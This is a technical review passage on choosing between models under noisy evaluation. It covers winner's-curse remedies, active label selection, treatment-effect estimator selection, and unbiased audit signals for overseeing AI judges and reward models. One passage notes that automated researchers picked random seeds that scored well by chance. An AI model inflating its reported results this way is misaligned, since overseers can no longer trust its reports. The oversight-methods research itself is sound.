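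Self-reported progress was most misleading when there was little room for real improvement. When the starting instruction was already good, loops with 16 questions had self-reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A lab that has already tuned its judge is in the same position, because most of the remaining differences between versions are noise.

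### Which remedies help

The simplest remedy is to score the winner on fresh cases that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang tested the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused questions, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is ordinary noise, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. Fresh cases correct the reported number but don't improve the lab's choice. If the lab uses the result to pick another candidate, those cases are no longer fresh, because they have become part of the selection.

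Fresh data also fails if the same bias affects both the choice and the check. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that matches refugees to cities, in which no matching could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. They used a standard method, predicting each refugee's prospects in each city and picking the matching with the best predictions, and still estimated gains of around 60%. They also prove that such false gains can remain when the models used for choosing and checking are trained on separate halves of the data. Both models can overestimate the same options, and the choice favours those options. A lab would run this risk if it chose a policy with one reward model and checked it with another trained on similar raters.

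Shrinking scores towards the mean needs no new labels. The lab reports the winner's lead multiplied by the estimated reliability. Its accuracy depends on how well the lab guesses the true differences between candidates. In the simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinkage stayed accurate under heavy noise when the assumed spread of effects was right, but it shrank too much when the true effects were larger than assumed. Hu and Tang applied shrinkage to 151 runs with 16 questions. It removed most of the overstatement on average, but errors in the reported gain still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings.

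A third option is to accept a change only on strong evidence. Shawn's rule works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and counts only the problems that either the old version or the new one solves, but not both. The stake grows by half when the new version solves the problem and halves when the old one does. The system accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the system checks the results, so it can stop early. But it applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless edits could produce five false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang add that the limit no longer holds if the system first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the same problems across rounds.

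In the runs with the harmful instruction, Shawn's rule accepted the one real improvement and nothing else. That improvement was worth 57 points or more, however, so it was easy to detect. When Shawn made the instruction less harmful, the rule gained 14 points and simple acceptance gained 18. Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs tested three other strict rules, and none of them beat accepting any higher score:

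- A threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points lower on average.
- Choosing on half the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points lower. Neither this difference nor the previous one was statistically significant.
- A standard significance test gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points on the question-sorting task.

With so few questions, a strict rule also rejects many real improvements. Simple acceptance may be stricter than it looks, because a version that won by luck has an inflated score that later candidates must beat. Thresholds therefore seem better suited to protecting a method that already works than to an early search, when large gains remain.

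Finally, the lab can limit how many times it uses a test. Hu and Tang measured the effect of repeated use with GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts and here chose among them using 16 questions. After 1,000 scored answers on the question-sorting task, the reported gain was about 20 points too high. After 2,250, it was 26.5 points too high, while the real gain stayed at about 19 points. Rerunning one method with different random seeds also counts as using the test, and a later section describes automated researchers that chose the seeds that scored well by chance.

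### Spending labels on the leading candidates

Besides skipping the cases on which all 20 candidates agree, the lab can get more out of each label by skipping those that only separate weak candidates from each other. Active model selection does this by using the labels collected so far to choose which case an expert labels next.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, developed a method of this kind called CODA, for models that sort cases into fixed categories. It starts without any labels:

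1. It adds up all the candidates' predictions on each case to get a provisional answer.
2. It compares each candidate with these answers to estimate which categories that candidate tends to confuse.
3. From these estimates it computes the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
4. For every unlabelled case, it works out how much the label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best. An expert labels the most informative case, and CODA updates its estimates and repeats the last two steps.

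Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text tasks with between 9 and 240 candidate models each. In more than half of the tests, it found a model within 1 point of the best after fewer than 25 labels, and in more than 80% it needed fewer than 100. They report that CODA needed upwards of 70% fewer labels than the previous best method. Over the first 100 labels, it had the lowest total regret on 18 of the 26 tasks.

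These savings depend on the candidates' consensus being a useful guide and on each model's errors depending mainly on the category. CODA's total regret was 6.1 times that of labelling cases at random when the task was judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 2.3 times when it was spotting toxic comments. In both tasks, one category was much more common than the other, and some models strongly favoured one answer. On the grammar task, CODA ended up choosing a model that gave the same answer every time.

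The main risk for a lab choosing among judges is a biased consensus. If most of its prompts favour long reports, the provisional answers will too, and a prompt without that bias will at first look like one of the worst. Kay and colleagues also treated every label as correct. Experts who are right 70% of the time would have to supply many more labels, and a few mistakes could make a method that relies on a few dozen labels pick the wrong judge. The labelled cases aren't a random sample, so the winner's raw accuracy on them doesn't estimate its overall accuracy.

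A lab needs labels on more than the disagreements if it also relies on the judge's confidence, for instance by accepting its most confident verdicts and sending the rest to experts. Two judges can give identical verdicts on every report and still differ in value, because one may be most confident where it is wrong. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) reports 108 comparisons on nine datasets using a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily. Labels on the disagreements settled every choice based on accuracy but none based on this measure. Even with the best possible selection of cases, settling the latter took 56–57% of all the labels on average.

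## How does causal inference choose between estimates of an effect nobody can observe?

When a doctor gives a patient a drug, she finds out whether he recovers with it, but not whether he would have recovered without it. The drug's effect on him is the difference between the two outcomes, and only one of them can ever be observed. Researchers still build models that predict the effect from a patient's age, medical history and test results, and they have to choose between these models without knowing the drug's true effect on any patient.

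What the models try to predict is the conditional average treatment effect, the average effect among patients who share the characteristics x:

τ(x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among patients with characteristics x

Here Y(1) is a patient's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. If 60% of a group would recover with the drug and 50% without it, τ is 0.1 for that group. For a model that predicts an effect of f(x), the error that selection tries to minimise is

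error(f) = average of (f(x) − τ(x))²

Researchers call this error, or its square root, the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE). Despite the name, a higher PEHE means a less precise model. Seeing both outcomes for every patient would not change the models' ranking because, as Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, individual variation around the group average adds the same amount to every model's error.

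The candidates differ in how they make predictions. A T-learner fits one model of outcomes to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. An S-learner fits a single model, with the treatment as one more input. Other learners predict the effect directly. Researchers can build any of these with simple methods such as linear regression or flexible ones such as boosted decision trees, so they soon have dozens of candidates.

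### Three kinds of score

The simplest score measures how well a model predicts the outcomes that did occur:

average of (Y − m(x, W))²

W is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and m(x, W) is the model's predicted outcome under the treatment the patient received. This score needs no assumptions about the missing outcomes, but it can pick the wrong model. Suppose doctors measure health on a 100-point scale. One model predicts 2 points too high with treatment and 2 points too low without it, so its squared error on outcomes is 4 and its estimated effect is 4 points too high. Another predicts 5 points too high in both cases. Its squared error is 25, so it ranks lower, but its estimated effect is exactly right. Models that predict only the effect can't be scored this way. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) therefore suggests using fit to outcomes only to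 weed out clearly bad components.

Researchers can instead fit a second effect model, g, to patients they have held back, and compare each candidate with it:

average of (f(x) − g(x))²

This works for every candidate and measures the right quantity. But the researchers now have to find a good g, which is the problem they started with.

The remaining option is to compare the candidates with each patient's pseudo-outcome ψ, which averages to τ(x) over similar patients:

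average of (f(x) − ψ)²

As with the noisy expert scores earlier, the noise in ψ doesn't change the expected ranking. There are several ways to compute ψ. The inverse-probability version uses the probability p(x) that a patient with characteristics x gets the treatment:

ψ = Y / p(x) for a treated patient

ψ = −Y / (1 − p(x)) for an untreated patient

If doctors treat one in four patients of some type, each treated patient's outcome counts four times, once for that patient and once for each of three untreated patients whose outcomes under treatment were not observed.

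The doubly robust version starts from a predicted effect and corrects it with the patient's actual outcome. If m₁(x) and m₀(x) are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, then

ψ = m₁(x) − m₀(x) + (Y − m₁(x)) / p(x) for a treated patient

ψ = m₁(x) − m₀(x) − (Y − m₀(x)) / (1 − p(x)) for an untreated patient

Its average is right if either the treatment probabilities or the outcome predictions are right, hence the name.

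The R-learner's score is built a little differently. It takes m(x), the average outcome of similar patients whatever their treatment, and checks whether the predicted effect explains how treated patients depart from it:

average of [Y − m(x) − f(x)(W − p(x))]²

If m and p are right, this equals the average of p(x)(1 − p(x))(f(x) − τ(x))² plus a constant. The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 where half the patients get the treatment and about 0.05 where 5% do, so an error of the same size counts about a fifth as much in the second group. The R-learner's score can therefore rank models differently than unweighted mean squared error would, even when m and p are right.

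### An example with a coin flip

Suppose a trial assigns treatment by coin flip, and 60% of treated and 50% of untreated patients recover. All the patients have the same characteristics, so the true effect is 0.1. If recovery counts as 1 and failure as 0, the pseudo-outcomes are as follows.

| | Share of patients | Inverse-probability | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 30% | 2 | 0.9 |
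| Treated, did not recover | 20% | 0 | −1.1 |
| Untreated, recovered | 25% | −2 | −0.9 |
| Untreated, did not recover | 25% | 0 | 1.1 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.48 | 0.99 |

No patient's value is close to 0.1, but both averages are exactly right. The doubly robust version is less noisy because its outcome predictions, here the correct 60% and 50%, remove part of the variation. Researchers would need about 2,370 patients with the inverse-probability version and 1,060 with the doubly robust one to have a 95% chance of distinguishing a model that predicts 0.1 for everyone from one that predicts no effect.

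The outcome predictions don't have to be accurate. If they were 90% and 80%, each 30 points too high, the doubly robust values would still average 0.1, and their standard deviation would rise only to 1.16. The average stays the same because the coin flip makes p exactly one half for every patient.

Without random assignment, the guarantee disappears. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which ones. Severe cases recover 40% of the time with the drug and 30% without it, and mild cases 80% and 70%, so the average effect is still 0.1. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The recorded recovery rates are then 48% for treated patients and 62% for untreated patients. Half of all patients get the drug, so a researcher would set p to one half, and both pseudo-outcomes would average −0.14, as if the drug did harm. The doubly robust formula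 can't correct this error, because severity wasn't recorded and the formula protects only against a bad model of the recorded variables.

Pseudo-outcomes also get very noisy when some patients are very unlikely to receive one of the treatments. If p is 0.01, a treated patient who recovers has an inverse-probability value of 100.

### Estimating the gap between two models

A researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better can estimate the difference in their errors directly. Gao (2024), in *Trustworthy assessment of heterogeneous treatment effect estimator via analysis of relative error*, starts from the identity

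error(f₁) − error(f₂) = average of [f₁² − f₂² − 2(f₁ − f₂)τ]

The square of the unknown effect τ has dropped out, leaving only τ to the first power. Gao replaces τ with the doubly robust pseudo-outcome. This gives the same number as subtracting one model's pseudo-outcome score from the other's, so the models' ranking doesn't change. The method does add a valid confidence interval for the difference. If the interval contains zero, the data don't settle which model is better, and no model is chosen.

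If the researcher knows the treatment probabilities, the estimated gap is unbiased however bad the outcome models are. An estimate of one model's own error involves τ², so it can still be biased when the outcome models are bad. In one of Gao's tests with deliberately poor outcome models, estimates of that error came out negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. The interval for the gap also narrows as the two models' predictions get closer, for the same reason that noise mattered less when a reward model and a judge gave similar scores.

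Gao tested this on ACIC 2016, a data-analysis competition benchmark that combines real characteristics from a study of pregnancies and births with simulated treatments and outcomes. With poor outcome models, 90% intervals for a single model's error almost never contained the true value, but intervals for the difference between two models' errors stayed reliable. When one model was only modestly better, separate intervals for the two models were often too wide to show which was better.

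Later work tries to make the method safer on ordinary medical records, where researchers must estimate the treatment probabilities. Researchers fit the model of treated outcomes to treated patients, but the formula applies it to everyone, including types of patient that doctors rarely treat. Guo and colleagues fit the outcome models so that the intervals remain valid even if those models are wrong, provided the model of treatment probabilities is right. On two benchmarks with known effects, their 90% intervals contained the true gap 96% and 94% of the time, and they identified the better model 80% and 94% of the time.

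However, those figures come from the best setting of a tuning parameter. On one of the benchmarks, data on twin births, other settings identified the better model as little as 38% of the time. Guo and colleagues could see which setting worked because they knew the true effects, but a researcher with real patients would have to guess.

With many candidates, pairwise comparisons run into the winner's curse. *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo and Gao, 2025) gives a method for choosing a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability. It tests each candidate against a weighted mix of its rivals, with most of the weight on those that seem to outperform it by the widest margin, so adding very poor candidates doesn't make the test much less sensitive. In trials with seven deliberately similar models and a 90% target, the set left out the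 best model in only 2–4% of runs. It included 0.5 to 0.8 wrong models on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for a simpler test.

A researcher can also average the candidates instead of picking one. *Causal Q-Aggregation for CATE Model Selection* (Lan, 2023) uses the doubly robust score to choose the weights. The main part of the regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 to 100 about doubles it. The result doesn't require any candidate to be close to the truth.

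### Which score picks the best model?

To test the scores themselves, researchers need data with known true effects, which usually have to be simulated. *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of this kind. Its latest version compares 34 selection criteria on 78 datasets, with 415 candidate models for each dataset. Seventy-five of the datasets come from ACIC 2016. The other three come from generative models that imitate real data, two on job training and one on twin births.

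The table shows selection regret as a percentage of the best candidate's error.

| Criterion | ACIC 2016 | Job training (CPS) | Job training (PSID) | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 56% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| Second estimate, T-learner | 56% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| Second estimate, S-learner | 95% | 90% | 74% | 29% |
| Inverse-probability | 321% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| R-learner's score | 400% | 83% | 67% | 60% |

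Mahajan and colleagues conclude that doubly robust criteria and criteria that use a related correction called targeted learning are good defaults. Comparing models with a second T-learner worked just as well. But on ACIC 2016, the best criteria in the table chose models with 56% more error than necessary.

Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, reached a different conclusion in a smaller and more controlled study. They simulated outcomes so that they could vary, one at a time, how complex the effect was, whether assignment was random, and whether a linear model could represent the effect. The ten candidates were five types of learner, each built once with linear regression and once with boosted trees. Pseudo-outcome criteria did best overall, though no criterion was best in every setting. The R-learner's score often came closest to the perfect choice,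 while comparison with a second estimate tended to do badly throughout.

The two studies therefore disagree about second estimates and about the R-learner's score. The disagreement about second estimates probably comes from how well the researchers built them. Mahajan and colleagues tuned the models behind every criterion with an automated search over many types of model, while Curth and van der Schaar used either linear regression or boosted trees, and in some settings the linear version could not represent the effect. How well a second estimate works as a criterion depends on the model behind it. The table supports this, since replacing the T-learner with an S-learner raised regret from 56% to 95% on ACIC 2016. The same change to the outcome models raised the doubly robust criterion's regret from 56% to 93%, so that criterion also depends on good tuning when assignment isn't random.

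The R-learner's poor performance is harder to explain. One possible reason is that it gives less weight to errors for patients who are almost certain to get the treatment or almost certain not to. Curth and van der Schaar used treatment groups of equal size in their main tests, and when they made the sizes unequal, the R-learner's own effect estimates worsened the most. Neither study tests whether this weighting explains why their results differ.

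The two studies also summarise their results differently. Curth and van der Schaar object that averaging over many datasets hides the conditions under which a criterion fails. Their objection was to an earlier version of the larger study, which found no dominant criterion, but the latest version still averages the 75 ACIC datasets. An average is useful to someone who knows nothing about their own data, but the controlled study can be more informative if they know that assignment was random or that the effect is probably simple.

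Both studies judge a criterion by the accuracy of the predicted effects, which may not be what a hospital needs. If doctors treat everyone with a positive predicted effect, predictions of 0.01 and 0.5 lead to the same treatment. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* therefore recommends choosing the model whose treatment decisions would give held-out patients the best estimated outcomes. This criterion is closer to the hospital's goal, but the estimate can be poor. Curth and van der Schaar left such criteria out, partly because they had done badly in an earlier benchmark, even when judged by the outcomes of the treatment decisions.

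### Congeniality bias

Curth and van der Schaar use the term congeniality bias for a criterion's tendency to give better scores to candidates built the way it is. Suppose a drug has no effect on young or old patients and an effect of 0.3 on middle-aged ones, with equal numbers in each group. The best straight line through these effects predicts 0.1 for everyone. If the second estimate g is this line, a candidate that is the same line gets a measured error of zero, while a candidate that is right about every group gets 0.02. Their true errors are 0.02 and zero, respectively. Fitting g on different patients doesn't help, because a straight line still can't represent an effect that occurs only in the middle group.

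To measure the bias, Curth and van der Schaar looked at the cases where a criterion missed the best candidate, and counted which type it chose instead. Comparison with a second S-learner was especially likely to pick another S-learner, and comparison with a second R-learner also favoured its own type. Pseudo-outcome criteria showed less of this bias, as one would expect, since they include each patient's actual outcome, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of model. Criteria built with boosted trees also tended to pick boosted-tree candidates, and all criteria built with linear regression except the pseudo-outcome ones tended to pick linear candidates.

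Selecting models by their fit to observed outcomes avoids this bias because it uses no second model. But even among models that do predict outcomes, it favored those that predicted outcomes better and effects worse. Reweighting the patients to correct for non-random treatment made no difference.

### Checking against real trials

Simulated outcomes may favour some models by accident. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, instead start from real randomised trials. They draw a deliberately biased sample from each trial, train the models on it as if it were ordinary observational data, and score them on the full trial, where they know the treatment probabilities. Their score estimates

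Q(f) = average of [f(x)² − 2f(x)τ(x)]

Q is the model's error minus the average of τ(x)², which is the same for all models, so ranking models by Q gives the same order as ranking them by error. A model that predicts no effect for anyone has a Q of 0, so a model with a positive Q has a larger error than that one.

Yu and Sun tested 16 types of model on 43,200 samples from 12 datasets, and 62% of the estimates were worse than predicting no effect. Where at least one estimate beat that baseline, 80% still had larger errors than a model that predicts the same effect for everyone. A selection method can therefore pick the best candidate and still return a model that is worse than a simple baseline, unless such baselines are among the candidates. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) made a similar comparison after a software company released a new feature.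 On the outcome the feature was meant to change, models that let the effect vary did modestly better than one that held it constant. On other outcomes, letting the effect vary seemed to add only noise.

In *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, Panagopoulos (2026) compared models on 112 partly simulated datasets and five real ones, and found that rankings from the simulated data often didn't hold on the real data. X-learners, which refine the T-learner's predictions, and a neural network called DragonNet did best on the simulated data, while doubly robust and R-learners did best on the real data. Even on the simulated data, the model with the lowest error in its predicted effects ranked, on average, only 10th to 13th out of 19 on three measures of how well models pick out the patients who benefit most.

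Part of this disagreement may come from the measures that Panagopoulos uses on real data. They compare the raw outcomes of treated and untreated patients without correcting for differences between the two groups, which is a problem on benchmarks where treatment wasn't random. Some also don't measure how close a model's predictions are to the true effect. Yu and Sun point out that one of them gives a model the same score even if all its predictions are too high by 1. Still, both large benchmarks of selection criteria rely on simulated outcomes, so their rankings of the criteria may not hold on real data either.

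### What carries over to AI oversight

A lab can use much of the same reasoning to choose between a reward model and a judge. When the gap between two methods is too small to show which is better, the lab can report a set of leading methods instead of a single winner. It should include trivial baselines in the comparison, such as a judge that always prefers the longer report. A lab that scores its judges against another model's verdicts also risks congeniality bias, because it may favour judges similar to that model.

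Randomization guarantees an unbiased pseudo-outcome in a drug trial, but this guarantee doesn't carry over to ratings of research reports. In the trial, researchers correctly record either the treated or the untreated outcome for each patient. Because a coin flip decides which one, the patients whose treated outcome is known are, on average, like those whose treated outcome is missing. The pseudo-outcome is therefore unbiased even if the researchers' beliefs about the drug are wrong. When people rate research reports, however, the true quality may be missing for every report, and no weighting of the ratings can recover it if the raters share a bias.

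Drug trials have the same weakness when the people who record the outcomes are biased. Suppose the doctors in the coin-flip trial know who got the drug, and their hopes for it lead them to record 70% of treated patients as recovered when only 60% were. The pseudo-outcomes would then average 0.2 instead of 0.1, even though the assignment was random. A lab can get a guarantee like the trial's by choosing at random which reports to send to experts, but that guarantee covers only what the experts can judge without bias.

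## Where can an overseer get an unbiased signal, and how noisy is it?

A lab that can't have experts read every report can still estimate how often they would approve by sending them a random sample. Other proposals require less from people. Specialists can rule out wrong answers without knowing the right one, and an overseer can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree, or score models by how well their answers help predict one another's. Each of these signals has a guarantee, but the guarantees cover different quantities and rest on different assumptions.

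### Expert checks on randomly chosen cases

Say the lab's agent has written 8,000 short reports and 2,000 long ones. If experts read them all, they would approve 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones, or 82% overall. The lab can check 180 of the reports. It suspects that the long ones are worse, so it gives each long one a higher chance of being checked. On average, it gets the following results.

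| | Reports | Chance of a check | Checked | Approved | Weight | Approved × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 72 | 100 | 7,200 |
| Long | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

The experts approved 122 of 180 reports, or 68%. To correct for oversampling long reports, the lab divides each result by the report's chance of selection, as in inverse-probability weighting of patients, and adds them up. This gives 8,200 approvals out of 10,000, the correct total. The lab needs a record of those chances to compute the weights.

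The lab can base a report's chance of being checked on anything it knows beforehand, such as the report's length or a model judge's verdict. Hand-picking reports doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, because nobody knows each report's chance of being picked. A reviewer who picks suspicious-looking reports will find more bad ones at every length than a random draw would, so weighting by length doesn't correct the bias. A fluent report with a buried error may have no chance of being picked, and then no weighting of the other reports can make up for its absence.

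Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend that human experts check a random sample by default when a model judge grades agents. Their estimate also uses predictions of the experts' verdicts to reduce noise. They prove that the estimate stays unbiased even if those predictions are wrong, because the lab controls how the sample is drawn. In their simulation of four agents, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

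A simple random sample of 180 reports would estimate the 82% figure with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The plan in the table is no less noisy, because it checks long reports too often. Ideally, the chance of checking a report is proportional to the standard deviation of the expert's verdict, a measure of how unpredictable the verdict is. This is 0.5 for long reports and 0.3 for short ones, so the lab should check long reports only 1.7 times as often as short ones, which would reduce the noise to about 2.5 points. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, giving every case the same chance of being checked produced a variance only about 8% above the ideal, so a lab that is unsure of the ideal chances can use equal ones.

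Ordinary confidence intervals are no longer reliable if the lab checks the results as they come in and stops once they seem decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases, checking the results after each case. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

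As with the hopeful doctors in the drug trial, random selection doesn't correct biased judgments. Ameur and colleagues define success as what the expert accepts. If experts approve every sound report and also a quarter of the unsound ones, an approval rate of 82% means only 76% of the reports are sound. The lab would still get 82% if experts checked all 10,000 reports. Real experts may do worse, as the *BMJ*'s experiment with planted errors suggests.

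### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

Some questions need more expertise than any one person has. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still know that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments. The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field.

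1. The lab picks one of the K options at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is the right answer.
2. If the specialist says yes, the lab has an ordinary label.
3. If the specialist says no, the lab records whether the model had chosen that option.

Because the lab picks at random, a ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. A model that answered correctly never chose it, and a model that answered wrongly chose it with probability 1/(K − 1). If A is the model's accuracy and r is the share of ruled-out options that match the model's answer, then

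r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

For instance, a model that gets 70% of four-option questions right is wrong on 30%. The ruled-out option matches its answer in a third of those cases, so r is 0.1 and the formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Multiplying r by K − 1 also multiplies its noise. With n labels,

variance from ruled-out options = (K − 1)² r(1 − r) / n = 0.81/n

variance from ordinary labels = A(1 − A) / n = 0.21/n

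The lab therefore needs about 3.9 times as many labels as with ordinary grading. For K options and a model with accuracy A, the multiple is 1 + (K − 2)/A, so it rises quickly with the number of options and is highest for weak models. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71. The lab needs fewer labels if it also uses the cases where the specialist says yes, which are a quarter of the total when K is 4. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. In the example, the lab would then need 2.25 times as many questions as with ordinary grading.

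The estimate is unbiased only if the lab, not the specialist, chooses which option to ask about. If specialists instead ruled out the most tempting wrong option, and the model chose that option in 60% of its mistakes, r would be 0.18 and the estimated accuracy would be 46%. If they ruled out an obviously wrong option that the model never chose, the estimate would be 100%.

The specialists also have to be right. If they reject the correct answer one time in ten, the model with 70% accuracy appears to have 64%. Like errors in the expert labels discussed earlier, these mistakes shrink the gap between two models but don't reverse it, provided they are equally common on every kind of question.

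Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from known answers instead of asking specialists, so their experiments test the statistics but not whether real specialists make reliable judgments. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with ten options per question, the model's accuracy on the full set was 78.0%. Three methods came close to that figure on average over three runs, but with very different amounts of noise.

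| Labels per run | Average estimate | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary | 78.3% | 2.4 points |
| 300 ruled-out options | 77.0% | 8.0 points |
| 300 ordinary and 2,700 ruled-out options | 78.0% | 1.8 points |

The method did worst on a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose a company's industry from 16 options. The model was right around 20% of the time, and the estimate of its accuracy from ruled-out options had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, even with 15 ruled-out options per report.

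Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to guide two programs, ADAS and AFlow, that search for good ways to organise an AI agent's work. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but Yin and colleagues tried two scores and reported whichever did better. One was the corrected accuracy, and the other was the raw rate at which the agent avoided the ruled-out option. With ADAS, the raw rate led to 47.2% accuracy on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.4% for the corrected score, while the corrected score was ahead by 6 points on medical abstracts. They attribute the difference to the extra noise in the corrected score. But the correction multiplies real differences and noise by the same factor, so both scores rank any set of agents identically on the same labels. The difference is more likely due to chance or to how the search programs use the size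 of a score.

Few research reports come with a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that one could draw up such a list for debugging, since the engineers responsible for each component can say that the fault isn't in theirs.

### Accuracy from agreement

If the lab has several raters and no trusted labels, it can still learn something about the raters' accuracy from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this idea to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patients' records when the true entries are unavailable. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority answer. It uses the guess to estimate each rater's error rates, then revises the guess by giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates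 stop changing.

Three raters are enough to show why this can work. Suppose each one judges whether reports are sound, is equally accurate on sound and unsound reports, and errs independently of the others. Let c₁₂ be the share of reports on which raters 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. This equals the correlation between their verdicts if half the reports are sound. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

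c₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₂) − (1 − p₁)p₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The same holds for the other pairs. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of reports, 1 and 3 on 68%, and 2 and 3 on 63.5%, the correlations are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.27. Multiplying the two that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1's accuracy:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.36 / 0.27 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 72.5% for rater 3. Two raters wouldn't have been enough, because a correlation of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%.

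Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove a version of this result for any number of raters, who may err more often on one kind of case than the other. They note that agreement rates alone don't show whether raters are better or worse than chance. Raters who are right 10%, 20% and 27.5% of the time agree exactly as often as raters who are right 90%, 80% and 72.5% of the time, so one has to assume, for example, that most raters do better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, also use agreement among three raters at a time, and prove that the estimated accuracies converge on the true ones if the raters' errors are independent.

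The estimate is moderately noisier than it would be if the lab knew the right verdicts. With 1,000 reports, the estimate of rater 1's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points instead of 0.9. The lab can reduce this noise by having the raters judge more reports, without paying for any expert labels.

Shared mistakes distort the estimate much more. Suppose a fifth of the reports rely on a statistical method that all three raters misunderstand, so all three give the wrong verdict on those reports. They are as accurate and independent as before on the rest. The raters now agree more often, so the formula gives a higher estimate of their accuracy.

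| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 72% | 91% |
| Rater 2 | 64% | 85% |
| Rater 3 | 58% | 79% |

The model estimates three unknown accuracies from three rates of agreement, so it fits perfectly and no data are left to test whether the errors are independent. Adding shared errors to the model creates more unknowns, and the data then hold too little information for a unique estimate. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this problem in the evaluation of diagnostic tests.

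More raters help if only a few of them share a mistake. Parisi and colleagues show that when a single group of raters pursues its own target, the pattern of agreement changes in a recognisable way, as long as the other raters are independent and judge the truth. But if every rater judges whether a report reads smoothly, their verdicts could show the same pattern as those of raters who judge soundness, and the formula would measure how well each one recognises smooth writing.

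Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their error rates is as noisy as that of

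n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer 91–93% of the time on a benchmark for reward models, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 judges. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't make their errors independent.

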